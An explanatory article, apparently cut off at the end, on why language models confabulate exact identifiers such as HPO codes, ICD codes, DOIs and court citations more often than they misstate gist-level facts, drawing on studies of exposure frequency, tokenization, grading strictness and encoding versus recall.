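# Why language models get exact numbers and codes wrong more often than the gist

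## What exact identifiers are and how a model produces a fact

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. When people use such models to look up facts, a model often describes a thing correctly and then gives a wrong number or code for it. The running example here is the medical sign ataxia. NLM's *Ataxia MeSH Descriptor Data 2026*, an entry in the subject vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine, describes it as an "impairment of the ability to perform smoothly coordinated voluntary movements". Ataxia also has an entry in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Each HPO term has a label, a list of synonyms and what *The Human Phenotype Ontology project* calls a "unique and stable identifier". The identifier for ataxia is HP:0001251.

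Suppose a user asks a model that has no internet access what ataxia is and what its code is in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). The model writes a sound paragraph about unsteady gait and the cerebellum, then gives the code HP:0001250, which is the code for seizure. This example is invented, but recorded errors are much like it. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT 3.5, when asked for the code of "vascular dilatation", answered with the term "arterial dilation" and the code HP:0012824. The ontology does not contain that term, and the code belongs to the concept "Severity". *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of how well models write medical guidelines, reports that GPT-4.1 gave the code 8854/1 for a benign tumour of fatty tissue. The digit after the slash records how a tumour behaves, and it should have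 been 0, for benign. A 1 means that the tumour's potential to become malignant is uncertain.

An exact identifier is a string that is right only if every character is right, such as a database code, a court case number, an episode number or a DOI (the digital object identifier that publishers attach to a paper). Exact doses and dates are similar. A gist-level fact can be paraphrased or approximated and still be right, so "ataxia is a loss of coordination" and "people with ataxia move clumsily" are both acceptable. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) classifies the mistakes that experts found in model answers about research papers, and one entry is "High-level concepts correct but details wrong". The experts also found wrong DOIs in otherwise valid references, and a citation to page 13 of a ten-page article.

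A confabulation is a specific, plausible and false answer that a model presents with no sign of doubt. Most of the literature calls this "hallucination". *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes one type as "fabricating plausible but incorrect information", and *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model "confidently asserts it as fact". *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the objection that "confabulation" lends software lifelike properties. Here the word describes only the answer, not any intent behind it.

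### Four properties that usually travel together

HP:0001251 is arbitrary, rare in text, useless unless it is entirely right, and several tokens long (a token is a chunk of text that a model reads and writes as a unit). Any one of these properties could cause errors on its own.

An arbitrary identifier gives no hint of what it names. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) contrasts such codes with lexicalized identifiers, which resemble the name of the thing they identify, as TP53 resembles "tumor protein p53". Someone who had never seen TP53 could come close to guessing it from that name, but nobody could work out HP:0001251 from the word "ataxia", or even from a complete understanding of the disorder. The National Library of Medicine's code for the same condition is D001259. The two codes share the digits 00125, apparently by coincidence, and neither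 can be derived from the other.

An identifier can be rare even when its topic is familiar, because rarity here depends on how often the training text contained the name and the identifier together. A doctor's letter or an encyclopedia article can discuss ataxia at length without giving its code. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, found that HPO terms appear in biomedical papers far more often than their codes do.

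An identifier has to be entirely right because people use it to look up a specific entry. The code for ataxia is HP:0001251. HP:0001250 matches it in six of seven digits but is the code for seizures. The number of wrong digits doesn't even show how serious the mistake is, because HP:0001253 also differs by one digit and does mean ataxia. CFDE's *Ataxia (Phenotype)*, a page in a US biomedical data portal, lists it as one of four synonyms of HP:0001251.

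Other facts have some of these properties but not others. Nothing about France implies that its capital is called "Paris", but the pairing is so common and short that models get it right. The gene symbol TP53 has to be exact, but most of it can be inferred from the protein's name. An error on an HPO code therefore doesn't show which property caused it, and experiments have to vary one property while holding the others constant.

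DOIs are meant to carry no meaning, but parts of them can be predictable. The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a chapter of its handbook, defines the syntax as the number 10, a full stop, a code for the registrant (usually a publisher), a slash, and a suffix of any length that the registrant chooses. It states that "nothing at all can or should be inferred from the number", and the international standard, ISO's *Information and documentation*, likewise defines a DOI name as an "opaque string". These rules tell readers what they may rely on, but a statistical model can still exploit publishers' habits. A publisher's papers tend to share a prefix, so the journal's name narrows the first half of the DOI. Some suffixes also contain a journal or book number. Crossref's *Constructing your identifiers*, guidance from an agency that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, permits this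 and also allows bibliographic details, though it notes that they have no meaning within the system. The rest is usually a serial number or an internal code, which neither the title nor the subject of the paper determines.

Doses and dates are easier to infer from context. Tablets come in a few round strengths, related drugs often have similar ranges, and a paper that discusses an event of 2023 cannot date from 2020. A model that hasn't memorized the exact value can still produce one close to it. The table shows roughly where the common cases fall.

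| Item | What can be inferred | Exposure | Length | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO code | The format | Low, even for familiar conditions | Three chunks of digits after the prefix | None |
| DOI | The publisher's prefix, sometimes part of the suffix | Low for most papers | Often ten tokens or more | None |
| Court case number | Often the year and type of case | Low outside famous cases | Several tokens | None |
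| Episode number | The season or rough position | High for popular series, low for most podcasts | One or two tokens | None |
| Dose | The usual range for the drug and patient | High for common drugs | A number and a unit | Small, and it depends on the drug |
| Date | The decade, often the year | High for famous events | A few tokens | None for the day, though the year alone is often enough |

### How a transformer writes a code

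Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A small separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, parts of words, punctuation marks and, in GPT-4 and Llama 3, runs of one to three digits. HP:0001251 becomes HP, a colon, 000, 125 and 1. The code for seizure differs only in its last token.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 3.1 model). The network keeps one vector for every position in the text and revises it through a stack of layers, from a few dozen to more than a hundred. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, with h for the vector at one position:

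h′ = h + attention(h, earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. It weights each earlier position by how well its content matches a query computed from the current position, then adds a weighted mix of that content to the current position. In the question "What is the HPO ID for ataxia?", attention lets the end of the question draw on the word "ataxia". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Many researchers think the MLP layers store much of what a model has learned about named things.

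After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 100,000 or more tokens in recent models. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network on the longer text to get the next token, so the code comes out in pieces.

Training uses the same step. The network predicts each token in a stretch of real text from the tokens before it, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the layers) to make the true token more probable. Wang and colleagues describe the aim of their own training run as maximising the sum of log P(next token | tokens so far). This procedure does not build a table with a row for ataxia. In *When Less Is Not More*, Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) suggest that a model picks up an HPO code when papers print it close to the term, and they reproduce a passage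 that puts "ptosis", a drooping eyelid, beside HP:0000508. They infer this from how such models work, since they could not inspect GPT-4o's training text. What training leaves in the weights is called the model's parametric memory, which is what the model can state without documents or tools.

The prompt that Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi used ends with the instruction "Return only the code in format HP:1234567", so the model can produce the letters and the colon without remembering anything about ataxia. It also needs little memory to produce the 000 that follows, because 34% of the ontology's 18,988 codes start that way. The last four digits distinguish ataxia from the other terms in that range. About 6,500 of the 10,000 possible endings after 000 are in use, so a random guess in this range would match a real medical term roughly two times in three. A valid code in the right format is therefore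 weak evidence that the model has stored the pairing between the term and its code.

Length and the all-or-nothing standard also have a simple arithmetic. If q is the question and the right code consists of tokens c₁ to cₖ, the probability of writing the whole code is

P(c₁ | q) × P(c₂ | q, c₁) × … × P(cₖ | q, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

Suppose the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the right token has a 90% chance at each step. A code that takes three tokens then comes out right 73% of the time, and one that takes ten, as a long DOI might, comes out right 35% of the time. Usually only one sequence of characters is correct, and no later token can repair a wrong digit. A description can be worded in a huge number of ways that a competent reader would accept, and its chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Even if the model picks a clumsy word early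 in the sentence, there are still many good ways to finish it.

A model can still get a long string right when its parametric memory of the code is strong, because every factor is then close to 1 and the product stays high. Even ChatGPT 3.5 gave the right codes for hypertension (HP:0000822) and diabetes mellitus (HP:0000819), which are as long and arbitrary as the code for ataxia.

### Recalling a value and copying it

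A model recalls HP:0001251, the code for ataxia, when it produces the code from its weights. If the code is already in the prompt, because the user pasted a page or a search tool fetched one, the model can copy it instead. It uses attention to locate the entry for ataxia in the earlier text and reproduces the code token by token, so its weights don't need to contain the code.

The two tasks give very different results. Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, gave GPT-4o 1,820 phrases for neurological signs and asked for the best HPO term and its code. Unaided, it got 62% right. When the models in the study failed without help, they usually gave a correct or nearly correct term with a code that belonged to something else, almost exactly as in the ataxia example. With twenty candidate terms and their codes in the prompt,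 GPT-4o got 85% right. Part of that gain may have come from help in choosing the term, so the comparison does not isolate memory for the code.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner measure because it counts codes that do not exist. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label hospital discharge notes with codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. When the models wrote codes from memory, between 11% and 19% of the codes were absent from the current US release. When they chose from five retrieved candidates per phrase, GPT-5.2 wrote no such codes and each Claude model wrote one, but the models still often picked a real code that disagreed with the reference labels. The researchers work for Emtelligent, a company with a competing product, but that interest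 hardly affects a count that anyone can check against the official release.

The question is therefore why a model that answers from memory, without documents or tools, gets identifiers wrong more often than descriptions of the same entities. Neither the obscurity of an entity nor the general weakness of the model can fully explain the difference, because both requests concern the same entity and go to the same model. The cause has to lie somewhere between the training text and the written answer. The code for ataxia may never have been stored in the weights (a failure of encoding), or it may be stored but not retrieved when the question is asked (a failure of recall). The model may also retrieve the code of a related sign, or begin the right code and get the last digit wrong. A separate question is why the model wrote HP:0001250 when it could have written that it did not have the code.

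## How much more often exact identifiers are wrong

The gap in accuracy between exact identifiers and descriptions is wide for medical codes, narrower for medical statistics and hard to establish for American court cases. A fair comparison would ask one model for both the code and the description of the same thing, and grade both answers equally strictly. Few researchers have done exactly this. Some gave the model a description and asked only for the code, while others compared two sets of questions that differ in format as well as subject. The percentages therefore do not all measure the same thing.

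### Medical codes

*Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test similar to the ataxia example. The researchers gave 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases to GPT-4o and asked it to name the most obvious HPO terms in each, with their codes. GPT-4o produced 117 terms. It got 67 of the codes (57%) wrong, and 40 of the terms (34%) do not exist in the ontology.

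These counts overlap, because an invented term cannot have a right code. Apart from the 40 terms it invented, GPT-4o gave 77 real medical terms. If the researchers counted the code of every invented term as wrong, GPT-4o gave a wrong code for 27 of the real terms, or about a third. On the same assumption, the larger of two Llama 3.2 models gave a wrong code for 28 of its 38 real terms, and the smaller for 36 of 37.

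GPT-4o's terms covered every feature that a panel of experts considered standard in only 13 of the 27 pictures, but they still helped doctors. Ten junior doctors who saw GPT-4o's suggestions, and could check them on the ontology's Chinese website, described the pictures correctly 67% of the time, compared with 20% for ten others who searched the website without suggestions. The wrong codes did these doctors little harm because anyone with the right term can look up its code.

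A model can also misread a photograph, which is unrelated to its memory for codes. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* by giving each model the text description of a code and asking for the code itself. They used more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from a year of care at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. GPT-4 did best. According to a Mount Sinai press release, it got 45.9% of the codes right in ICD-9-CM, an older American version of the International Classification of Diseases. *AI integration in nephrology* (2024) reports that GPT-4 got 33.9% right in the newer and more intricate ICD-10-CM and 49.8% in CPT, a list of codes for medical procedures. Llama 2 70B stayed below 3% in all three systems.

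GPT-4 was given the gist every time, so misunderstanding the condition can explain few of these errors. Many of the wrong codes belonged to similar conditions, and some did not exist. The models did better on codes that were frequently used, short or concisely described.

*AI integration in nephrology* also reports a counterexample, in which ChatGPT 4.0 gave ICD-10 codes for kidney disease with 99% accuracy in two rounds of testing. A single specialty uses a small part of the classification, and the codes that kidney doctors use every day probably appear in a lot of text. A model can evidently recall some codes almost perfectly, so GPT-4's scores in the Mount Sinai test were low partly because that test contained many unusual codes.

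Newer models still invented codes in the SNOMED CT test that Born and colleagues reported in November 2026. When the models wrote codes from memory, 18% to 54% were invalid, depending on the model and on how the prompt set up the task. That range is higher than the paper's separate figure for codes missing from the current US release. GPT-5.2 was most likely to make up a code for WBC, RBC, Plt, MCH and MCV, abbreviations from a routine blood count that nurses know well.

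A SNOMED code ends in a check digit, which software can compute from the other digits to catch typing errors. In most of the set-ups, that digit was wrong in more than 99% of the made-up codes, so a simple program could have rejected nearly all of them without looking them up in the vocabulary.

None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026 without tools, so the figures cannot show how often those models invent codes. The figures also don't show a trend, because the studies tested GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on different vocabularies and tasks.

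### Medical statistics

Medicine also contains many numbers that are not codes, such as the share of patients with a disease who have a particular symptom. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on such numbers and on facts expressed in words, using questions drawn from one database of published findings. A semantic question asked, for example, which of several symptoms is most common in a disorder. A numeric question asked the model to choose the range that contained a statistic, not to give the exact value. All 2,542 semantic questions and 22,000 numeric questions included "I do not know" as an option.

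| Result | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic questions right, of those answered | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Numeric questions right, of those answered | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Semantic questions right, of all asked | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| Numeric questions right, of all asked | 54.7% | 39.0% |

The paper's abstract gives Claude's numeric accuracy as 63.7%, but the results table shows that this is the share of numeric questions Claude answered at all. It answered 61.3% of those correctly. The shares of all questions answered correctly can be calculated from the same counts if "I do not know" gets no credit.

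Among answered questions, the gap between numeric and semantic questions is 12 points for GPT-4 and 7 for Claude. But Claude declined 36% of the numeric questions and only 5% of the semantic ones. If refusals count as failures, its gap grows to 24 points, while GPT-4's hardly changes. The 7-point gap is the right one for judging how often Claude states something false, but the 24-point gap matters more to a user who wants a number, since a refusal leaves them without one.

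The question formats also make the gap hard to interpret. A semantic question could have up to five right answers, and the totals include fractions, which suggests partial credit. A numeric question had one right answer, usually among three ranges, so guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would be right 47% of the time, not far below GPT-4's 57%. A test that required the exact percentage would surely have produced lower scores.

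Two physicians and four medical students answered 100 of the numeric questions and got 82% right, compared with 64% for Claude and 56% for GPT-4. Several of the researchers worked for Kahun Medical, which built the database and sells a diagnostic tool based on it, so they had some interest in showing that general chatbots do poorly.

### Court cases

Lawyers identify an American decision by its citation. *Brown v. Board of Education* is 347 U.S. 483 because it begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the *U.S. Reports*. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked four models for citations and thirteen other kinds of information about real federal cases. The study used 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court and ran more than 800,000 queries in all. The best model, GPT-4, had the following results on Supreme Court cases when the prompt contained no worked examples.

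| What the researchers asked for | GPT-4's failures | What a guess could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the Court affirmed or reversed the lower court | 40% wrong | Half right |
| Whether two cases agree | 46% wrong | Half right |
| The citation | 62% wrong | Almost nothing |
| The author of the majority opinion | 80% wrong | Roughly one in nine, for someone who knows that year's justices |
| The year in which the Court overruled the case | 81% wrong | Little |
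| A case that the opinion cites | 92% wrong | Little |
| The factual background | Contradictory answers for 46% | Not applicable |
| The core legal question | Contradictory answers for 57% | Not applicable |
| The central holding | Contradictory answers for 60% | Not applicable |

The holding, the legal principle that a decision establishes, is the gist of the case. The researchers measured errors in holdings and citations differently, so GPT-4's similar results in the table don't necessarily mean it was about as bad at the gist as at the citation. They could check citations against a database. For holdings they had no answer key, so they asked the same question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. They did this for 100 cases at each level of court.

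Dahl and colleagues treat the share of contradictions as a minimum rate of hallucination. This holds for pairs of answers, but a contradiction proves only that at least one answer in the pair is false. If 60% of pairs contradict, at least 30% of the individual answers are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because two answers can agree and both be false. GPT-4's error rate for holdings could therefore be half its error rate for citations or well above the citation rate.

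Questions with a definite answer are easier to compare, and citations did not have the worst results among them. GPT-4 gave the right citation for 38% of Supreme Court cases, which nobody could do by guessing. It correctly said whether the Court had affirmed or reversed in 60% of cases, only slightly better than tossing a coin. Allowing for guessing, the model had stored more citations than outcomes. In cases from the federal district courts, it named the wrong court 83% of the time and gave the wrong citation 61% of the time, even though a court's name is less exact than a citation.

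The researchers had expected citations to be easy and put them in their "low complexity" group because a citation appears in a predictable place at the top of a decision. Averaged over the tasks, errors did increase with complexity. Legal writing may also help, since lawyers usually print a case's citation right after its name, while few texts print the code HP:0001251 right after the word "ataxia".

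GPT-4 also described the cases poorly because most of them were obscure. The researchers spread their sample evenly over time, starting in 1794 for the Supreme Court, and did not favour famous decisions. Errors fell sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. A model can describe a case correctly but get its identifier wrong only if it has learned something about the case, and GPT-4 apparently had not done so for many of these.

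Weaker models fit the expected pattern better. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 gave wrong citations for more than 90% of Supreme Court cases and practically all lower-court cases. Some of GPT-4's figures may understate its errors because the researchers counted a refusal as "not a hallucination". With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave wrong citations for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases, although on most other questions it made more errors about lower-court cases. Refusals could partly explain this difference, though the researchers say that refusals were generally rare.

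For the question about cited cases, the researchers matched the volume, series and page number in each answer against the citations in the opinion. An answer that named a cited case but gave the wrong page would therefore have failed, just as a scholarly reference with the right title but the wrong DOI would fail a DOI check. The 92% failure rate includes both answers that named the wrong case and answers that gave the wrong numbers for the right one.

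### Dates, measurements and relationships

Numbers are not always the hardest facts to recall. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, built a large database from Wikidata and Wikipedia and used 2,000 of its facts to test GPT-4o without any documents. A typical question was when Albert Einstein was born. On English questions, GPT-4o's error rates by type of fact were:

- dates and periods, 34.2%;
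- relationships between people or organisations, 31.7%;
- quantities such as measurements, 16.5%;
- locations, 12.8%.

The sampling plan implies about 170 English questions of each type, so each percentage could easily be off by six or seven points. The difference between dates and relationships is too small to be meaningful, but both were clearly harder than measurements and locations.

If digits were the main problem, measurements should have been among the worst and relationships among the best. A better explanation may be how much the model's other knowledge narrows down the answer. A person's nationality suggests where they were born, and a mountain's range suggests its approximate height. Hardly anything about a person suggests their spouse's name, and a wrong name can't be approximately right. A spouse's name is therefore more like an HPO code than a measurement is. But the study did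 not test this explanation, and the result for measurements also depends on how close an answer had to be to count as correct. Shen and colleagues converted units and date formats before comparing answers, but do not describe a margin of error.

The researchers classified GPT-4o's mistakes. In 34% of them, it confused related entities, such as ones with similar names. In 28%, it substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth. Another 24% had the right unit but the wrong value, and the remaining 14% included values with no obvious origin. Many of the false answers were real facts about something else, just as HP:0001250 is a real code for something other than ataxia. The database also contains identifiers, but the researchers left them out of this test, so its results can't be used to compare identifiers directly with other facts.

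Records of ordinary use offer weak evidence of the same pattern for dates. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined 400 real conversations with 25 models from 2023 and found hallucinations in 31% of all answers and in 60% of answers about dates, times and calendars. The 400 conversations covered 24 topics, so the 60% figure rests on few examples. The researchers also attribute it to poor reasoning about time. Miscounting the days between two dates, for example, is a calculation error and not evidence of poor memory for dates.

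### Whether strict grading explains the gap

All these comparisons are arguably unfair to exact answers. A description can be correct in many ways, so a model that had learned a code and a description equally well would still look worse at the code.

A language model can get the year of an event right and the exact date wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958, but Bils was born on December 1, 1958. Every answer is wrong if graded on the full date but correct if graded only on the year.

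To measure how much grading matters in general, the researchers listed several acceptable answers to each of 12,452 questions, from the most specific to the vaguest. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list goes from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. Google's PaLM 2-L matched the most specific answer 49.5% of the time. Accepting vaguer answers raised its score by 5.6 percentage points, and the remaining 44.9% of its answers were wrong at every level.

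More lenient grading helped so little because the model rarely gave a vague answer and usually named a particular town. The scoring compared words, so a wrong town would normally earn nothing even if it was in the right county. The researchers therefore also sampled several answers to each question and had a language model state what they had in common, so that three different days in 1958 became "1958". With this method, accepting vaguer answers added nearly 20 points. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, the share of correct but vague answers rose from about 5% to 20%, and that of wrong answers fell from 50% to around 36%.

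A model could score well on such a test by being uselessly vague, so the researchers also measured how informative its answers were. An answer that matches the i-th most specific level earns

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where λ sets how quickly the credit falls. The most specific answer earns 1, each vaguer level earns less, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. Combining the sampled answers improved this score as well as accuracy, because it replaced many false details with vaguer truths.

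Strict grading therefore hides some of what a model has learned, mostly the gist. ChatGPT, for example, had the right year for Bils but the wrong day. The contrast was sharpest for obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply, but its accuracy levelled off when vaguer answers were allowed. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of those vaguer answers must have been guesses, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest that someone was born in Russia. The answers in the experiment were also names of people, places and organisations, so it did not test how much lenient grading would help with codes.

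Some codes can be partly right. In ICD-10-CM, the code for pain in the left knee is M25.562, where M25 is a category of joint disorders and the later digits give the symptom, the joint and the side. A model that gets only the last digit wrong may have the right joint on the wrong side of the body. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) reports that most near misses in this system happen at the last or second-to-last level. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025) reports that, on real clinical notes, a model with extra training on the code list produced the exact code 69% of the time and the right category 87% of the time. More than half of its wrong codes were therefore in the right category.

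HPO codes have no such levels, and no grading scheme can count a nonexistent code as correct. At least a tenth of the codes that the models in Born and colleagues' study wrote from memory did not exist.

The numeric questions about medical statistics accepted a range of answers, but accuracy on answered questions was still 7 to 12 points lower for numbers than for facts in words. In the legal study, stricter scoring did not predict which questions were harder. GPT-4 failed on 31% of requests for a quotation from a Supreme Court opinion, which required nearly the exact words, and on 40% of questions that it could answer with "affirmed" or "reversed". Dahl and colleagues also conclude that differences in scoring do not explain their results.

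*Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* (Puts, Zegers and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in both directions on 100 diagnosis codes. Given the official description, GPT-4 wrote the right code 47% of the time. Given the code, it wrote a matching description 52% of the time, although it could use any wording. If the trouble lay in having to write an exact string, GPT-4 should have done much better at the second task.

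With only 100 codes, a difference of five points could easily be chance. GPT-4 also judged its own descriptions in a separate chat, where they had to refer to exactly the same code as the official text, so "knee pain" might have failed where the official text said "pain in left knee". Still, letting GPT-4 choose its own wording made little difference. It struggled to connect codes with their meanings, whether it had to write the code or the description.

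## How often the model has seen the identifier

Hier and colleagues searched PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers, for the name and code of each of the 18,988 HPO terms. On average, searching for a name returned 30,903 papers and searching for a code returned 1.1. A few terms account for most of the ontology's use, so the typical code probably appears in no paper in the archive.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for every code. They also asked both models for the codes of 4,023 terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary for what proteins do and where they are found. These terms came from the branch that names parts of cells, such as the nucleus (GO:0005634).

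| | HPO | GO, parts of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Papers containing the name (average) | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Papers containing the code (average) | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Annotations per term (average) | 14.1 | 209.4 |
| Terms with no annotations | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Codes GPT-4o got right | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Codes Llama 3.1 405B got right | 9.3% | 16.7% |

An annotation is a database entry in which a curator attaches a term to something, for example by recording that a disease causes ataxia. Many of these databases are public, so the number of annotations that use a term is a second rough measure of how often its code appears online.

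HPO names are about eight times as common as GO names, but HPO codes are much rarer than GO codes, and both models did about half as well on the HPO codes. If familiarity with the topic were enough, the models should have done better on the HPO. This comparison covers only two vocabularies, though, and they differ in other ways.

For terms that no curator had used, the models got only about 0.3% of codes right in the HPO and 0.4% in the GO. These terms explain only part of the failure, since the figures imply that GPT-4o got roughly 15% of the remaining HPO codes right.

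### From correlation to cause

To find out what predicted a right answer, Hier and colleagues recorded nine properties of each term. Four measured familiarity: the number of papers with the name, the number with the code, the number of annotations, and whether there were any annotations at all. The others were the length of the name, how varied the characters of the code were, whether the code began with 000, how deep the term sat in the ontology's hierarchy, and whether it had any narrower terms below it. The researchers combined the nine in a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a right answer from

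log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉.

Each x is one property, rescaled so that the weights b can be compared. In the HPO, the properties with the largest weights were the two annotation measures and, more surprisingly, whether the code began with 000. In the GO, they were the number of papers containing the code and the number of annotations. The length of the name and the term's place in the hierarchy mattered little.

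The regression correctly predicted whether GPT-4o would succeed for 95% of HPO terms, but predicting failure every time would have been right for 91%. A better measure is how well it ranked the terms. Given one term that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the regression rated the first as more likely to succeed about 95% of the time. It still identified fewer than half of the terms that GPT-4o got right.

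Hier and colleagues conclude that exposure is the main cause of success, but their data show only a correlation. They counted codes in PubMed Central, which is not the training text of either model. They also counted names and codes separately, so a paper that prints HP:0001251 in a table without using the word "ataxia" still adds to the code's count. Terms with many annotations are also likely to be basic, long-established concepts, whose codes might be easier to learn for some other reason.

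Researchers who train their own models can count exposures exactly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, counted how often each fact occurred, and measured recall against that count. But common facts could still be easier to recall for some reason other than frequency. Ruling that out requires randomly assigning how often a model sees each fact.

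In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how repetition affects memorization in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). They used a template to generate biographies of fictional people, each with nine details, including a birthday, a nationality and a UUID (a long random identifier). They then inserted each biography into the training text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Memorization rose with the number of copies, and because that number was random, the extra copies must have caused the rise.

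After 16 copies, the larger model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. In some of these tests, it only had to choose from a list of candidates. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. A question asking for the code for ataxia is similar, since it contains little besides the name.

The size of the training text and the timing of the copies also mattered. The same number of copies had less effect in a training text of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and by the end of training, the models had forgotten biographies that appeared only in the first quarter. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a few mentions of an HPO code would be heavily diluted. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, and *Hubble* tested none as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

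Wei and colleagues also found that a model could memorize one detail of a biography and miss another that had appeared the same number of times, so how often a detail appeared cannot explain that difference.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the 405B model, on the HPO codes for 800 terms. At first it got 22 of the codes right, or 2.8%. They then trained it on all 800 for 20 rounds, with five differently worded prompts per term in each round, and it learned 71.9% of them. Evidently an 8-billion-parameter model has room for hundreds of these codes, and this one had lacked enough training on them. But a hundred exposures to each code at the end of training, with little else to learn, are far more favourable than a few mentions scattered among trillions of tokens.

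The model also learned terms faster when their codes appeared in more papers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of papers, on a logarithmic scale, raised the rate of learning by 44%. The number of papers containing the name made no detectable difference. The model had presumably seen most of the names many times already, and this did not help it learn their codes.

### Repetition in a single form

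A code tends to appear in the same few forms, such as a table row with the term in one column and the code in the next. This may make it harder to recall than a fact that people state in many ways. *Facts in Stats* (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, concludes that a model needs to see a fact in varied contexts, not just repeated in one template. It also describes learning as a series of small updates that fade unless the fact comes up again.

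*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model new facts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on twenty invented facts, one after another, using either a single repeated statement of each fact or varied examples. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements and 36.8% when trained on varied examples. The questions included rewordings and applications of the facts, which varied practice would help with, so the gap might be smaller for questions that used the original wording.

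*Hubble* reports a similar result. When biographies appeared many times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a name alone better if the copies were paraphrased than if they were exact duplicates.

Accuracy also depends on how much a model has to learn. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), researchers added growing numbers of invented facts to a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it with several kinds of question. As the number of facts grew, accuracy fell earlier on reworded questions than on direct ones. A model can therefore retain enough of a fact to answer one question about it but not another.

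### Missing facts and facts that are hard to retrieve

A wrong answer does not show whether the model never stored the fact (an encoding failure) or stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each and put the questions to 13 models.

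One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the word "bassist" and had it continue. These passages were typically about 100 words long. A second version used the same passage but ended with a question about the bassist's name. They reasoned that a model that had stored the fact should be able to reproduce it when the surrounding text was the same as in training.

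To test recall, they removed the passage. They asked who the bassist was, and also asked the reverse question, which band Paterson had formed with three members of Friends Again. Each question came in two wordings. The model answered every question eight times, and g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that were right. The definitions are then:

- the model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage;
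- it can recall the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage.

The researchers ran the recall questions with and without "thinking", the text that many recent models write before their final answer. They switched thinking off for the encoding test, since a model might otherwise work out an answer that it had not stored. Some of the results were:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with or without thinking |
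|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
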